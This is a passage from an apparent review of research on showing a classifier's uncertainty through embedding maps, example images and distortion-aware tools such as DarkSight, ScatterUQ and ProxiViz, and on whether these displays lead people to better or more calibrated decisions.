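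The photographs probably worked because they let people identify the leaves themselves. Few participants would have known the species by name, but they could compare the new leaf with labelled ones. They could also see details that the classifier's 14 features left out. This fits Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that people improve on a model when they have information it lacks.

The rose charts more accurately showed the features the classifier used, but they were less useful for judging its output. The researchers had left out the feature names to keep the charts simple, so people could compare the shapes but couldn't reason about what a difference meant.

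The layout mattered less. With photographs, people made similar decisions in all three layouts, although they found the grid the most helpful. With charts, they made better decisions using the tree or the graph, even though they rated the grid easiest to understand. So people who felt they understood a display did not reliably use it well.

Of the three layouts, the graph most resembles an embedding map. Some participants found it hard to read, and one complained of having to "jump all over the map" to compare leaves. But the graph contained only a few selected examples joined by lines, and the software spaced the leaves without regard to how similar they were. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about examples but very little about maps with hundreds of points whose positions are meant to show how similar they are.

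The study also doesn't show whether people can tell a reliable model from an unreliable one. The researchers described each layout as a different classifier, but the same classifier made all the recommendations. Participants also got feedback after every decision, which most users of a real classifier wouldn't get. But some of the benefit seems to have come before the feedback. When the examples were photographs, people tended to lower their stated trust after a wrong recommendation even before they learned it was wrong.

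### Nearest neighbours or typical examples?

The most similar examples aren't always the most useful. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) showed 98 English speakers handwritten digits from Kannada, an Indian script. Each person judged whether a classifier had labelled each of 36 digits correctly, and it was wrong on half of them. Each digit appeared beside three training examples from the class the classifier had predicted.

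One group saw the new digit's nearest neighbours, the examples that the classifier represented most similarly to it. The other group saw typical examples, which the researchers chose because they resembled the median image of the class in the regions that most influenced the classifier.

| | Nearest neighbours | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of wrong labels (5 = correct) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
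| Rating of right labels (5 = correct) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Correct judgements | 65% | 70% |
| Time per digit | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

Typical examples made people more sceptical of wrong labels but not of right ones. The two groups' reported trust in the system and satisfaction with it did not differ detectably.

Nearest neighbours can make a classifier's mistake look reasonable. If the classifier mislabels an oddly written digit, the closest examples from the predicted class may be odd in the same way. A typical example of that class makes the mismatch easier to see. Embedding maps could make mistakes look reasonable too, because the points around a new input are its apparent nearest neighbours. Someone who sees a few strange Chihuahuas around a Havanese mislabelled as a Chihuahua may conclude that the label is plausible.

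In this experiment, Ford and Keane took all three examples from the predicted class, but a map can also show nearby inputs from other classes. If several of the neighbours are Havanese, the viewer has a reason to doubt the "Chihuahua" label. Designers could combine maps and examples by marking a typical photograph of each breed on the map, so that people could compare the new dog with both those photographs and its neighbours. Some tools, such as ScatterUQ, already show training examples alongside a scatter plot.

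## Which designs show uncertainty more faithfully, and do they improve decisions?

ScatterUQ is one of several designs meant to correct the faults of an ordinary t-SNE map. Some designers build the map from the classifier's predictions or plot far fewer points. Others draw the uncertainty on the points themselves or show viewers where the map distorts the data. Most of the evidence for these designs comes from measuring the maps. The few controlled experiments tested tools that show distortion, and participants answered questions about the structure of a dataset, not about whether to accept a classifier's label.

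In *Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 papers on unreliable maps and found many proposals for new techniques but few studies of how to evaluate or interpret them. De Bodt and colleagues call for larger user studies in which people explore data with a specific goal.

### Building the map from predictions

When t-SNE places points by their features, it ignores the classifier's confidence. *Interpreting Deep Classifiers by Visual Distillation of Dark Knowledge* (Xu, Park and colleagues, 2018) introduces DarkSight, a map that uses only the classifier's probabilities. "Dark knowledge" is the information in the full list of probabilities, including those of the classes the classifier didn't choose. Suppose a classifier gives one photograph 95% for cat and 3% for dog, and another 95% for cat and 3% for airplane, with the remaining 2% split the same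 way. Both photographs have the same confidence and predictive entropy, but the second list is odder because cats look more like dogs than like airplanes.

Xu and colleagues set out four principles for a map of a classifier:

- Points cluster by predicted class, and confidence falls steadily from the centre of each cluster outwards.
- Classes that the classifier often confuses have clusters close together.
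- Inputs with unusual lists of probabilities are easy to spot.
- Points that are close together have similar probabilities.

They argue that t-SNE usually keeps similar points together but often fails on the other principles.

To make the map, DarkSight trains a second, much simpler classifier whose only input is a point's position on the plane. The software moves the points and adjusts the simple classifier at the same time, until the simple classifier's probabilities at each point match the original's. It minimises

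L(Y, θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ D(P_T(·|xᵢ), P_S(·|yᵢ; θ))

Here P_T(·|xᵢ) is the original classifier's list of probabilities for input xᵢ, and P_S(·|yᵢ; θ) is the simple classifier's list at position yᵢ. Y is the set of all positions, θ is the simple classifier's settings, and N is the number of inputs. D measures the mismatch between the two lists by averaging the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions.

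The simple classifier gives each class a hill on the plane, shaped like a t-distribution. To calculate a class's probability at a point, it multiplies the height of that class's hill there by how common the class is, then divides by the total of these weighted heights for all classes. The blurry Chihuahua, with probabilities of 66%, 24% and 10%, therefore belongs where the three weighted heights are in the ratio 66:24:10. If its point sat further up the Chihuahua hill, where the simple classifier gives 90%, 7% and 3%, D would be about 0.18 and training would push the point back down. On this map, unlike an ordinary t-SNE map, position is directly related to confidence.

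Using only two coordinates, the simple classifier chose the same label as the original for at least 99.7% of images in each of three collections, including one with 100 classes. The probabilities were harder to match. The average mismatch was 0.02 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 but 0.38 for the 100-class collection, about twice the mismatch of the misplaced Chihuahua. So on a map with many classes, a point can be in the right cluster but too close to its edge or too far from it.

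Xu and colleagues compared DarkSight with t-SNE maps of the probabilities, the raw scores and the last layer's features, trying perplexities from 2 to 80 for each. They coloured 500 handwritten digits by predictive entropy. Judging by eye, they found that DarkSight put the low-entropy digits near the cluster centres and the high-entropy ones further out, while t-SNE scattered both throughout each cluster.

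For birds and planes in CIFAR-10, DarkSight joined the two clusters with a curve. A box drawn around part of the curve held 38 images that the classifier was unsure about. Along the curve, the probability of "plane" fell smoothly as the probability of "bird" rose. On the t-SNE maps, the same 38 images were piled up in a small area, where a viewer could easily miss them. A false gap hides ambiguous images like these, which an analyst looking for doubtful labels would want to open first.

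t-SNE scored better than DarkSight for small neighbourhoods, and worse for large ones, on a computed measure of how similar neighbouring points' probabilities were. On both kinds of map, some neighbouring clusters belonged to classes that the classifier seldom confused, although clusters that touched on a DarkSight map tended to belong to confusable classes. In another computed test, the classifier could decline to label images in sparse parts of the map, and DarkSight generally identified unreliable predictions better than the t-SNE maps did.

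All of this concerns how well the map reproduces the classifier's probabilities, which can themselves be wrong. If the classifier calls a cat a dog with 99% confidence, a faithful map would place the cat near the top of the dog hill. Inflated confidence would also make the classifier look more decisive, as on a DeepView map. The researchers' case studies suggest that a developer could learn from the map, for example that several 2s mistaken for 7s had long top strokes and no curl at the bottom. But the researchers didn't test whether anyone else would find such patterns or make better decisions with them.

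### Plotting fewer points

*ScatterUQ* (Li, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) instead shows one new input beside a few training examples. Its classifier stores a prototype for each class, which is the average feature vector of several labelled examples, and gives higher probabilities to classes whose prototypes are closer to the input. It also gives the input an outlier score. A score of 0.99 means that an estimated 99% of familiar inputs lie closer to their nearest prototype than the new one does. A high score can indicate that the input belongs to none of the known classes, which softmax probabilities cannot do.

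The user sets two sliders, one for the highest acceptable outlier score and one for the lowest acceptable confidence. The software then chooses between three kinds of plot:

- If the prediction is confident and the input looks familiar, the plot shows examples of the predicted class, so that the user can check that the input belongs with them.
- If the input looks familiar but the classifier can't settle on a class, the plot shows examples of the two closest classes, such as shirts and T-shirts.
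- If the input looks unfamiliar, the plot shows examples of the closest class. A handwritten 6 given to a clothing classifier appears beside sandals, whose thin loops it vaguely resembles.

Hovering over a dot brings up the example itself.

Li, Jorgensen and colleagues drew 600 of these local plots with 12 or 23 points each, and 10 global plots with 610 points each. They compared the plots using computed measures.

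| Plot | Stress (lower is better) | Shepard fit | Continuity | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local PCA | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Local t-SNE | 47.30 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Global PCA | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

Stress measures how much the distances on the plot differ from the original ones. The very high stress for t-SNE is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because t-SNE doesn't try to reproduce the scale of the data. The usual formula divides the squared differences by the squared original distances, so a perfect copy drawn ten times too large would score 81. The Shepard fit is a fairer comparison because it usually depends on the order of the distances, not their size, and PCA still did better on it (0.94 against 0.82 for t-SNE).

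"Trustworthiness" in this table has nothing to do with people's trust. It measures whether a point's neighbours on the plot are also its neighbours in the original data:

T = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ (r(i, j) − k)

Here n is the number of points and k is the number of neighbours considered. The inner sum covers only false neighbours, the points that are among i's k nearest on the plot but not in the data, and r(i, j) is point j's true rank among i's neighbours. On a 12-point plot with k = 3, suppose every point has one false neighbour that should rank seventh. Each adds 7 − 3 = 4 to the sum, so T is 0.81. Continuity measures the opposite error, true neighbours that the plot has separated. The formula for T doesn't use the classifier's labels, so even a classifier that is wrong half the time could have a map with a perfect score.

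A map that scores well can also be unstable. In *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*, Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026) altered datasets slightly and measured the new maps. t-SNE scored well on the original datasets, but small changes to them could substantially alter the clusters and trails of points that a viewer would notice.

The comparison of local and global plots slightly favours the local ones, because a 12-point plot can't show a false neighbour from among the hundreds of points it leaves out. MDS is supposed to preserve distances, but it did worst of the four methods on local plots, with a Shepard fit of only 0.32. That makes similar comparisons of methods hard to trust without knowing the settings. The central result is still plausible, since there is far less to distort when a plane holds one or two classes instead of ten.

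The researchers chose their design goals by interviewing machine learning engineers. They did not test whether the tool helps its users, and left that for future work. The leaf experiment indirectly supports showing training examples, because people who could compare photographs made nearly perfect decisions. It doesn't show that the scatter plot around the examples adds anything.

ScatterUQ's way of choosing examples also has a weakness. If the classifier confidently labels a Havanese "Chihuahua", the plot for confident predictions contains only Chihuahuas, so the user can't compare the dog with other Havanese. The confidence score won't reveal this kind of mistake either.

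### Drawing uncertainty on the points

A designer can also keep the t-SNE layout and change the dots. In *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues (2024) drew uncertain images as large, transparent circles and certain ones as small, solid circles, so a viewer doesn't have to guess uncertainty from a point's position.

The uncertainty scores came from a small network attached to an image classifier. It learned to rank images by the classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong each prediction was. For any two training images, where image 1 has the higher loss, the penalty is

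max(0, 0.1 − (u₁ − u₂))

where u₁ and u₂ are their uncertainty scores. Scores of 0.70 and 0.40 bring no penalty, while 0.45 and 0.40 bring a penalty of 0.05, because the gap is too small. After training on a large general collection, the network can score images from new collections without any labels.

Kirchhof and colleagues mapped photographs of six dog breeds in this way. Most dots in the middle of the clusters were small and solid, while many at the borders were large and pale. The certain photographs were typical of their breed, while many uncertain ones had awkward cropping or camera angles that hid the breed. Photographs that landed in another breed's cluster often had high uncertainty too, so readers can see a warning even on a dot deep inside the wrong cluster, which an ordinary t-SNE map doesn't provide.

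The warning is imperfect. On the full collection of pet photographs, the researchers tested how well the score separated images whose nearest neighbour belonged to the wrong breed from those whose nearest neighbour belonged to the right one. The AUROC was 0.74, which means that if you pair one image from each group at random, the score ranks them the wrong way round about a quarter of the time.

The score also responds to ambiguity in the image, not to unfamiliarity. It rose when the researchers blurred images or covered parts of them, but it was barely better than chance at separating the training collection from unfamiliar ones (an AUROC of 0.503). Kirchhof and colleagues wanted this, because a score meant for new collections would be useless if it flagged everything in them. But on a map of dogs, a sharp photograph of a teapot could appear as a small, solid dot, which marks an image with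 low uncertainty.

Their evidence for the display is their own inspection of one map, so we don't know how other people would read the circles. Some viewers might think a large dot means important rather than doubtful. Transparency is also unreliable where circles overlap. Four overlapping circles with 30% opacity have a combined opacity of 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, so a pile of doubtful images can look almost as solid as a certain one.

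The scores were also useful without a map. In a test that matched each pet photograph to its nearest neighbour, 22.8% of matches were wrong. Leaving the most uncertain 10% of photographs in each class unmatched lowered the error rate to 19.6%, and removing equally ambiguous photographs from the set of possible matches lowered it to 16.3%.

### Showing where the map is wrong

The strongest experimental evidence concerns ProxiViz, a tool that colours a map by distances in the original data. When the user moves the cursor to a point, the map turns white where the data are close to that point, blue where they are further away and black where they are furthest. A dark patch beside the cursor shows false neighbours, while a white patch on the far side of the map shows that the map has split a group.

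*Visualizing Dimensionality Reduction Artifacts* (Heulot, Fekete and Aupetit, 2015) tested ProxiViz with 24 data analysts who knew that maps distort data but weren't specialists in dimensionality reduction. The analysts answered questions about eight datasets, first with a plain map and then with ProxiViz. Half the questions were hard because the map was misleading or its clusters were poorly separated.

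| Question | Gain in accuracy, all questions | Gain in accuracy, hard questions | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this point an outlier, or mislabelled? | 16 points | 30 to 38 points | About twice as long |
| Do these two groups belong to the same cluster? | 35 points | 74 points | About twice as long |
| How many clusters are there? | No significant gain | No clear gain | About three times as long |

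(The paper gives the gains as percentages, which appear to be percentage points.)

The plain map misled people on the hard questions about whether two groups belonged together. Accuracy in the experiment's worst condition, apparently this one, was close to 5%, compared with 50% for guessing. It was this low because the researchers had picked cases where the map suggested the wrong answer, and people believed it.

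ProxiViz made the analysts more accurate, but the confidence ratings they gave after each answer didn't differ significantly between the two displays. They were about as sure of their wrong answers on the plain map as of their better answers later with ProxiViz. Confidence correlated only weakly with accuracy. In the final questionnaire, though, 18 of the 24 analysts said they had felt more confident with ProxiViz.

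ProxiViz shows distances from only one point at a time, so to count clusters, people had to move around the map and remember what they had seen. Some felt lost as the colours kept changing. When the clusters were well separated, the plain map gave a slightly better overview.

Practice may have exaggerated the gains, because everyone used the plain map first and then ProxiViz on the same datasets, with the maps rotated or flipped. Heulot and colleagues chose this order because people in a pilot had recognised the datasets when ProxiViz came first. However, practice alone is unlikely to explain a gain of 74 points.

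It is less clear how far the result extends to classifiers. The researchers chose datasets in which the true groups matched the original distances, so seeing those distances gave people the right answer. But a classifier's features can be wrong. If a network gives a cat features close to those of dogs, ProxiViz will correctly show that closeness, and the viewer may become more willing to accept the wrong label.

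Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren (2020) tested t-viSNE, a larger set of tools for inspecting t-SNE maps. It colours points by how crowded their neighbourhoods were in the original data and has separate charts of how well the map preserves neighbours and distances. The researchers gave t-viSNE to 14 people and the Embedding Projector, a similar tool from Google, to another 14. Both groups watched a tutorial and then did six tasks on a breast tumour dataset, including choosing settings, comparing the density of clusters and judging how well the map had preserved distances.

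The t-viSNE and Embedding Projector groups took similar amounts of time. On average, the t-viSNE group rated its tool 6.03 out of 7 for inspiring confidence, compared with 4.20 for the Embedding Projector. Some of the t-viSNE group's confidence seems to have been justified. Most people in both groups found the expected two clusters, but most t-viSNE users correctly said that the benign tumours formed the denser one, while most Embedding Projector users said the reverse.

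But Chatzimparmpas and colleagues analysed the answers informally and didn't check whether the most confident people were also the most accurate. They built the tasks around known problems with t-SNE that their tool was meant to solve, which they acknowledge may have favoured it. Several questions also had no single correct answer. The study is good evidence that analysts liked the tool, but weaker evidence that it improved their judgement.

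Density-preserving methods deal with the tumour problem by changing the layout. t-SNE and UMAP adapt to the local spacing of the data, so a tight group and a loose one can look equally compact. densMAP, a variant of UMAP, adds a term for local density to the objective, as O'Callaghan, Narayan and Cho explain in *densvis*, a software package that includes such methods. Loose groups then tend to stay loose on the map. This could show that a network represents photographs of one breed more variably than those of another. A loose group isn't necessarily an uncertain one, though, because the classifier may recognise a very varied breed with complete confidence.

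Other recent designs show how much a map changes from run to run. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) made up to 1,000 UMAP maps of each of 31 datasets and tried five ways to display the variation. One draws an ellipse around each point to show where it landed across the runs, which reveals unstable points but not how whole clusters rearrange. A row of separate maps shows those rearrangements, but single points are hard to follow from one map to the next.

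Stable positions can also mislead. When Nylund and colleagues mapped a single featureless cloud of points, UMAP produced almost the same false clumps every time, so every ellipse would have been small. Adding a little noise to the data before each run helped expose these clumps. Like Liu and colleagues' perturbation scores, the ellipses show how stable a point's position is, rather than how certain the classifier is about its label. Nylund and colleagues used computed measures and left the question of which displays help people to later research.

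*Distortion-aware Brushing for Reliable Cluster Analysis in Multidimensional Projections* (Jeon, Aupetit and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that corrects the map while people select clusters by brushing over points. Like ProxiViz, it addresses the structure of the data, so selecting a cluster more accurately wouldn't show whether the classifier had labelled its points correctly.

### Raising trust or supporting scepticism

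Researchers also disagree about what these displays are for. Visualization research on AI has long had the stated aim of enhancing trust. Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy skepticism in AI*, trace this partly to an assumption that people would be critical of AI and reluctant to adopt it. Research on "algorithm aversion" supported this assumption, finding that people may reject an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm outperforms human judgement, and that they become more willing to use it if they can adjust its output slightly.

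When people reject good advice, raising their trust can improve decisions. In the used-car experiment, people who saw the richer display overrode fewer correct verdicts. Much of the early research also served developers and specialists, who wanted to explore how a model worked and had time to do so.

Marai and colleagues argue that many people now rely on models too much. They describe clinicians who unconditionally accepted a treatment model's predictions, including some that the researchers knew were wrong. Physicians also trusted a tool for outlining the colon in scans, probably without knowing how limited its test data were. These are the researchers' own observations, so they don't show how common over-reliance is, but they do show that it occurs among experts in a field where mistakes are serious.

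Their most useful argument is that someone who already trusts a model has little reason to explore its weaknesses, so a complicated display that requires exploration may help mostly the people who are already sceptical. The treatment model came with a gallery of similar patients, which the people who helped build it loved but other users ignored. This argument is a problem for ProxiViz, which shows nothing until the user moves the cursor, and for ScatterUQ's hidden photographs.

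Marai and colleagues therefore want displays that prompt doubt without requiring a click. In one example, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon shows how much data supports the model's recommendation. A second prediction, based on similar patients, appears beside the model's own to make the clinician pause. The designers also considered text warnings, which people tend to ignore, and more prominent markers, which covered the prediction. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiment on whether the icon or the second prediction improves decisions.

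General scepticism, like general trust, doesn't distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time and a display makes people override ten more labels out of every 100. If they choose those labels at random, they will spoil about nine correct labels and have a chance to fix only one incorrect one. Marai and colleagues want something closer to calibrated trust than to a complete rejection of AI. A display can achieve that only if it makes people doubt mainly the labels that are incorrect.

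More detail also gives people more to misread. In the experiment with two digit classifiers, a few people found the map's background shading confusing, and in the admissions experiment simple question marks worked better than a full distribution. Detail also takes time to read. If someone spends ten seconds on each of 500 labels, the work takes about 83 minutes, and a display that doubles the time adds another 83. Opening the detailed view only for the 50 least confident labels would add about eight minutes, but then nobody would use it to check labels that the classifier got wrong with high confidence.
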